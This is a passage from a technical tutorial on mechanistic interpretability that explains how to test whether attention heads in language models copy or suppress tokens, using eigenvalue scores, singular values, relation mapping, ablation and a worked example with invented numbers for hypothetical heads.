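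The score also includes tokens that the head may never attend to. Jermyn and colleagues found signs that where information moves and what information moves are linked, so it is hard to understand one without the other. If so, an average over the whole vocabulary may mostly reflect cases that don't arise.

### Rare tokens and long vectors

Because the trace weights all tokens equally, the copying score can have the wrong sign for ordinary text. Suppose 1,000 common tokens make up 80% of a text and 49,000 rare ones make up the rest. If a head raises each rare token's own logit by 1 and lowers each common token's by 2, the average change over the vocabulary is +0.94, so the copying score is positive, but the average change over the text is −1.4.

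The whole spectrum can be weighted by token frequency as easily as the diagonal. If f_t is the frequency of token t and D is the diagonal matrix of these frequencies, then M D is the full OV matrix M with each column scaled by how often its token occurs. The eigenvalues of M D add up to Σ_t f_t M_tt, the average effect over the text, and the copying-score formula works as before. W_U also needs centring by subtracting the frequency-weighted average of its rows, so that each effect is relative to the tokens that actually occur.

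This code continues the earlier sketches and combines the main checks:

```python
# tokens: token ids from a large sample of text
freq = torch.bincount(tokens.flatten(), minlength=n_vocab).double()
freq = freq / freq.sum()

def diagnose(l, h):
    write = W_O[l, h] @ W_U                    # 64 x vocabulary
    read = W_E @ W_V[l, h // group]            # vocabulary x 64
    write = write - (write @ freq)[:, None]    # centre by frequency

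    small = write @ (freq[:, None] * read)     # weighted spectrum
    size = torch.linalg.eigvals(small).abs()
    own = (read * write.T).sum(1)              # effects on own logits
    push = (freq @ read) @ write               # the average column
    return {
        "weighted score": copying_score(small),
        "effective number": (size.sum()**2 / (size**2).sum()).item(),
        "text that lowers its own logit": freq[own < 0].sum().item(),
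        "tokens always raised": push.topk(10).indices.tolist(),
    }
```

If the weighted and unweighted scores have opposite signs, the weighted one is the better guide to how the head behaves on ordinary text. Weighting by attention, as in the search for suppression heads, is better still but requires running the model.

Bushnaq and colleagues also weight by data when they compare the OV circuits of different heads. Drawing test tokens from real text is a simpler way to get a similar effect. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* makes its random sequences by shuffling the tokens of real documents, to avoid tokens that the model rarely saw in training, whose vectors may be close to arbitrary.

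Tokens with long embedding vectors also count more in the trace, as they do in QK circuits. To correct for this, Elhelo and Geva rank tokens by how much W_OV lengthens or shortens their embeddings, then look at the strongest effects of the top tokens. They compared the token pairs found this way in GPT-2 XL with the largest entries of the OV matrix. On average, only 1% of all the pairs in either set appeared in both. A matrix's largest entries may therefore show which tokens have long vectors more than what the head does.

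The choice of tokens also affects how well a weights-based score predicts behavior. Elhelo and Geva compared their scores for Llama 3.1 8B with what the heads wrote when the model read short prompts. The correlation across heads was 0.73 for copying in general and 0.95 for copying names. It was only 0.36 for mapping a word to its last letter, but rose to 0.67 when each head could attend only to the word itself.

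## Confirming a candidate head by other measurements

A copying score far outside the random range makes a head a candidate. Before claiming that the head copies or suppresses, an analyst needs other measurements that can fail in different ways from the score. The table lists the main ones, roughly in order of increasing effort.

| Check | What it needs | Error it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal rank test | weights | the head raises other tokens more than the attended one |
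| Singular values | weights | nearly parallel eigenvectors make the spectrum look like copying |
| Relation mapping | weights and lists of word pairs | the head maps words to other words, or copies only one kind of word |
| Name copy score | the residual stream after the first MLP | the embedding matrix misrepresents what the head reads |
| Activation copying evaluator | runs on short random sequences | earlier layers change what the head reads, and so what it writes |
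| Ablation | many runs on text | the head is too weak, or attends too rarely, to affect predictions |

### Singular values

The singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

M = Σ_i σ_i w_i r_i^T

*From Weights to Concepts* (2026), a study of the image-text model CLIP, interprets each piece of a head's OV matrix as a direction the head reads from (r_i), a direction it writes to (w_i) and the strength of the connection between them (σ_i). The r_i are unit vectors perpendicular to one another, and so are the w_i.

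Singular values are never negative, and reversing the sign of M leaves them unchanged, so they can't distinguish copying from suppression. The angle between r_i and w_i can. If the two vectors of the full OV matrix point the same way, that piece copies, and if they point in opposite ways, it suppresses. The trace of M is Σ_i σ_i (w_i · r_i), which gives a second score:

alignment = trace of M / Σ_i σ_i

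Alignment is the average cosine between the read and write directions, weighted by strength. It differs from the copying score only in its denominator, which is the sum of the singular values instead of the sum of the absolute values of the eigenvalues. By an inequality due to Hermann Weyl, the first sum is at least as large as the second, so alignment has the same sign as the copying score and is never further from zero. The two measures are equal if the eigenvectors are perpendicular.

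A large gap between the copying score and the alignment is a warning. The matrix with rows (−1, −4) and (2, 5), which lowers its first token's own logit, has a copying score of 1 but an alignment of only 0.55. The three-token head that always pushes toward token 1 also has a copying score of 1, but its alignment is 0.33. Subtracting the average column from that head's matrix raises the alignment to 1, which shows that the constant push caused the gap. Alignment doesn't help with a head that copies only gender or number, because its matrix can be symmetric. The diagonal rank test is the right check for such a head.

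Researchers more often use singular vectors to identify a head's topic, by listing the tokens closest to each direction. *Traveling Words* (2023) describes a head whose directions mostly relate to jobs and industries, but reports finding no interpretable pattern in any first-layer head. It also points out that flipping the signs of both vectors in a pair leaves the decomposition unchanged. It is therefore arbitrary whether a token appears at the positive or negative end of one list, and only comparing the read and write lists gives information about copying.

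Campregher and colleagues examined Pythia 6.9B on prompts containing a false statement, but listed only one side. The top tokens for L20H18, the head that most favored the true answer, concerned locations and languages. The top tokens for L15H17, the head that most favored repeating the false answer, had little meaning beyond grammar. This would fit L15H17 being a general copier, but a one-sided list can't confirm it.

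A head can also be split into parts along its singular directions. *Beyond Components* (2025) learned a weight for each direction in GPT-2 small's name movers, L9H6 and L9H9, according to how much the direction contributed to the naming task. Some of the directions in L9H9 mainly direct attention to the first token of the prompt, which is unrelated to copying names.

### Mapping heads onto named relations

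Elhelo and Geva's relation scores treat copying as a relation between each word and itself. The test is stricter than for other relations because the head must raise the word's own logit more than any other. In Llama models, whose larger vocabulary has more variants of each word, the word's logit only has to be among the three raised most. A head counts as a copier if at least 15% of the words pass, and the same threshold applies to suppression.

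They chose the 15% threshold after trying the method on random matrices with the same mean and spread as each layer's OV matrices. In five of the six models, no random matrix passed for any relation. In the sixth, GPT-2 XL, 5 random matrices passed, compared with 250 of the 1,200 trained heads.

| Model | Copy common words | Copy names | Suppress common words | Suppress names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
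| GPT-2 XL | 35 | 71 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-2 | 15 | 25 | 7 | 9 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 11 | 27 | 5 | 9 |
| Pythia 12B | 9 | 23 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1 | 14 | 2 | 8 |

Names give much clearer results than common words. In Pythia 12B, one head suppresses every name tested, but no head suppresses more than 31% of the common words. An analyst who tested only names would overestimate how generally these heads copy or suppress.

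Llama's small counts leave out heads that contribute to copying. When Elhelo and Geva removed the 150 heads (about one in seven) with the highest copying scores from Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on a simple copying task fell from 100% to 6%. Removing random heads had no effect. Only two of those 150 heads had passed the threshold, so the other 148 must matter as a group. In GPT-2 XL, Pythia 12B and Llama 3.1 70B, accuracy was still 68% or 69% after similar removals, so other heads can also do the task.

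The code below continues the earlier sketches and computes both weight-based checks. For copying, each row of `pairs` holds the same token twice.

```python
def alignment(l, h):
    a = (W_O[l, h] @ W_U).T                   # vocabulary x 64
    b = (W_E @ W_V[l, h // group]).T          # 64 x vocabulary
    squares = torch.linalg.eigvals((a.T @ a) @ (b @ b.T)).real
    return ((b @ a).trace() / squares.clamp(min=0).sqrt().sum()).item()

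def relation_score(l, h, pairs, k=1, sign=1):   # sign=-1 for suppression
    source, target = pairs.T
    read = E.double()[source] @ W_V[l, h // group]
    effects = sign * read @ W_O[l, h] @ W_U
    top = effects.topk(k).indices
    return (top == target[:, None]).any(1).double().mean().item()
```

### The name copy score

Wang and colleagues used a copy score to confirm the name movers and negative name movers in GPT-2 small. The score replaces the embedding matrix with vectors from real sentences, taken just after the first MLP layer, and measures how often the head's OV circuit puts the name among the top five tokens. This would happen by chance about 0.01% of the time, so even a score of 10% would be far higher. The average over the model's other heads is therefore a more useful baseline, and the name movers far exceeded it.

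Unlike an embedding table, these inputs include the name's position and the first attention layer's output at that position. They omit what later layers add to the residual stream before it reaches a layer 9 head.

The score also assumes that the head attends to the name. Wang and colleagues checked this separately by running the model on the naming task. Across 500 samples, the more a name mover attended to a name, the more its output pointed along that name's unembedding direction, with a correlation above 0.81.

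A head's weights can copy names even if the head is inactive in the task under study. Elhelo and Geva's relation scores identified all three name movers and both negative name movers in GPT-2 small, along with 21 other heads that copy names. Wang and colleagues had classed six of those 21 as backups. Another was L8H11, whose weights copy 88% of names. On the prompt "This is a document about" followed by a name, its output promoted the name in only 23% of cases. When the prompt instead gave two examples of a name followed by an arrow and the same name, the figure rose to 92%. The OV circuit was the same for both prompts, so the difference came from what the head attended to and what the residual stream contained at those positions.

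Results for one kind of word may not hold for another. In Pythia 6.9B, Campregher and colleagues found that L24H5 favored repeating the false answer when the answer was a location but favored the true answer when it was a language. Its average contribution over all prompts was only 0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.78. A copy score based on one category would miss the opposite effect in the other, and an average over all categories would hide both.

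### The activation copying evaluator

The measure that Olsson and colleagues used for large models takes a head's output from a run of the whole model, so it includes the attention pattern and everything earlier layers have written. It has five steps:

1. Generate 25 random tokens, leaving out the most and least common ones, and run the model on them.
2. Multiply the head's output by W_U to get its direct effect on the logits.
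3. Subtract the mean effect and set negative values to zero (a ReLU), which leaves only the increases.
4. Divide the increase for the attended token by the increases for all the tokens in the sample.
5. Rescale the result to run from −1, if the head raises only other tokens, to 1, if it raises only the attended token. Average over 10 sequences.

Sequences of random tokens remove most of the ordinary reasons for predicting a word, such as grammar and topic. If a head raises the logit of the attended token on these sequences, it is therefore likely to be copying that token.

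A head whose output is unrelated to the token it attends to scores around −0.9 on this scale, because the attended token gets about one twenty-fifth of the total increase. On the eigenvalue score, the neutral value is zero. A suppression head scores −1 or close to it, which is hard to tell apart from −0.9. To test for suppression, an analyst should therefore reverse the sign of the head's output before step 3. A suppression head then scores high, while an unrelated head still scores around −0.9.

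A low score doesn't rule out copying either. A perfect copier that spreads its attention evenly over the sequence raises all the tokens alike, so no single token gets a large share. Olsson and colleagues also left out the start-of-text token by mistake. They note that without it, some heads that match prefixes on real text get anomalously low scores on random sequences.

Olsson and colleagues use a plot to support the claim that the evaluator agrees with the eigenvalue score in small attention-only models, but they give no correlation coefficient. They did not show the same comparison for their larger models with MLPs, so the agreement is established only where the theory behind the eigenvalue score is nearly exact. In a large model, an analyst should compute both scores for all heads and check how well they correlate before using one to confirm the other.

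Like the copying score, the evaluator is a ratio, so a head with a negligible output can score 1.

### Ablation and compensation

Ablation replaces a head's output with something uninformative and measures how the predictions change. If a copying head matters, removing it should lower the logits of repeated tokens, and removing a suppression head should raise them. The size of the change depends on the replacement, the text and which later components, if any, respond to the ablation.

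The simplest replacement for a head's output is zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later layers rely on the head's average output as a constant. They instead used its average output over sentences with three unrelated names, which preserves the information that the head is writing some name but removes which name it is.

Backup heads can hide a copying head's role almost completely. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5%. Of the eight backup heads they identified, four closely resembled name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied them, one copied the repeated name from its first occurrence, and one seemed to follow the subjects of clauses.

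Wang and colleagues suggest that dropout during training makes the model robust to missing parts, but they did not test this.

Measuring only the direct effect avoids the problem because it excludes changes in later heads. In their small models, Olsson and colleagues used another method, pattern-preserving ablation, which sets one head's output to zero while holding every attention pattern at its normal values. Later heads could receive different values but couldn't change where they attended. Since backup heads compensate mainly by shifting their attention to the name, this method should prevent most of the compensation. In an attention-only model, it is equivalent to subtracting from the logits every term that contains the head. In a model with MLPs, later layers can still react in other ways.

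Comparing a head's direct effect with the effect of fully ablating it is more informative than either measurement alone. If the direct effect is large and the full effect is small, the head contributes directly to the output, but other parts of the model compensate when it is removed. If both are small, the head probably isn't important for the text tested.

Checking whether a set of heads can perform a task by itself is a poor test for suppression heads. Wang and colleagues compared their 26-head circuit with a simpler one that left out the negative name movers and the backups. The simpler circuit came closer to the full model's logit difference, missing it by 0.1 instead of 0.46. But when they removed heads from both the circuit and the model, the simpler circuit no longer tracked the model's behavior. The effects of leaving out heads that oppose the answer and heads that support it can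 cancel out in the total logit difference.

Random heads are a necessary control. Campregher and colleagues increased the attention of random heads as they had for L10H7 and L11H10, using four seeds, and GPT-2 small mostly kept repeating the false statements. With multipliers above ten, intervening on random heads sometimes made the model give answers that were neither true nor the false one it had been given, so large interventions can damage the model in ways unrelated to the head's function.

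### How much copying heads matter to the model

A confirmed copying head may still contribute little to the abilities an analyst cares about. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, the use of earlier text to improve later predictions. Two recent studies divide in-context learning into abilities that depend on literal copying and those that mostly don't.

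In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. A function-vector head carries a compact representation of a task, such as "give the capital of this country". To find these heads, they took each head's average output on prompts with worked examples and inserted it into prompts whose example answers had been shuffled. A head scored higher the more this raised the probability of the right answer.

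The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score did not overlap in seven of the models, and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the others. The scores were still correlated, since function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile by induction score. Removing the top induction heads reduced accuracy on tasks with ten worked examples. But when Yin and Steinhardt kept the heads that were also among the top function-vector heads, accuracy in models above 1 billion parameters fell no more than when they removed random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially.

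Olsson and colleagues had used a different measure, how much lower the loss is at the 500th token than at the 50th. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this difference more than removing function-vector heads did, though the gap between the two effects narrowed as models grew.

Yin and Steinhardt identified induction heads by their attention on repeated random tokens and did not check the heads' outputs. Their set may therefore include anti-induction heads, and the effects of removing copying and suppression heads together could partly cancel. An eigenvalue score for each head would separate the two groups.

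Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Without Copying*, intervened in training instead. They trained two 1-billion-parameter models on 40 billion tokens. For one, they ignored the loss on any token that completed a pair already seen in the same context, so training did not reinforce copying such sequences. This excluded 31.7% of the tokens, which also indicates how much of ordinary text an induction head could help predict.

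The altered model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than the normal model's. Among tasks where the answer had to be picked out of the prompt, 24 showed a significant difference, and the altered model did worse on 23 of them. It did better on 13 of 21 tasks where the model had to produce a new answer. On capitals, for example, it scored 42.3%, compared with the normal model's 29.6%. It did much worse at labelling sentiment (15.8% against 64.1%), where the right label often appears among the examples. When the researchers removed examples containing the right answer, the altered model did better on 24 of 25 tasks.

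A stricter version of the training also ignored near-repeats, which excluded 52.5% of the tokens. That model was worse than the normal one on 18 of 24 tasks requiring new answers, but it had also learned from less than half of the text. The experiment therefore supports only the claim that a model can learn many of these tasks with much weaker copying. It didn't test whether a model can learn them without any copying, because even the altered model kept some ability to repeat.

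Şahin and colleagues also found that six of the ten heads with the strongest prefix matching in the altered model lowered the probability of the correct repeated token, which is a reason to check the OV circuit of every apparent induction head. The attention pattern may form easily. When the researchers inserted the output of a trained layer containing previous-token heads into a model with random weights, the highest prefix-matching score in later layers rose from 0.076 to 0.122.

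These results and the earlier finding that removing token induction heads stops Llama-2-7b from copying nonsense but hardly affects translation suggest that copying heads are essential for verbatim repetition but much less important for learning a task from examples. All the models in these experiments have 8 billion parameters or fewer.

### A worked decision

The three heads below are hypothetical, and all the numbers are invented. The heads belong to a model the size of GPT-2 small, where random heads have copying scores between about −0.05 and 0.05. For head C, the rank test counts the logits that the head lowers most, and the name copy score and activation score use the reversed sign.

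| Check | Head A | Head B | Head C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying score | 0.78 | 0.91 | −0.72 |
| Alignment | 0.66 | 0.12 | −0.58 |
| Tokens with their own logit in the top 10 | 85% | 2% | 81% |
| Name copy score | 97% | 9% | 94% |
| Activation score | 0.70 | −0.88 | 0.55 |
| Attention to the first token of ordinary text | 20% | 35% | 98% |
| Change in repeated words' logits without the direct effect | −1.10 | −0.02 | +0.01 |
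| The same, with the whole head ablated | −0.09 | −0.02 | +0.01 |

The weights, the random sequences and the direct effect all show that head A is a copying head. The small change after a full ablation suggests that later heads compensate, so the evidence doesn't show that the model needs head A to repeat words. The analyst could test for compensation by repeating the full ablation with attention patterns frozen. If later heads are compensating, the change should move toward −1.10.

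Head B is not a copying head, even though it has the highest copying score of the three. Its alignment is low, so it reads and writes in largely different directions, and almost no token raises its own logit much. Its activation score matches that of a head with no connection to the attended token. The next step is to compute the average column of its full OV matrix, because all of these results would be explained if the head raised the logits of the same few tokens regardless of which token it attends to.

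**Head C has a suppressing OV circuit but does not suppress much on this text.** It gives nearly all its attention to the first token, and the activation score doesn't reveal this because it ignores the size of the output. The analyst can say that head C would lower the logit of a word it attended to, but not that it is a working suppression head. Head C may behave differently on other text, since L8H11 copied names in one kind of prompt and rarely in another. The analyst should therefore search a larger and more varied sample for passages where head C attends to ordinary words, then repeat the ablation on those.
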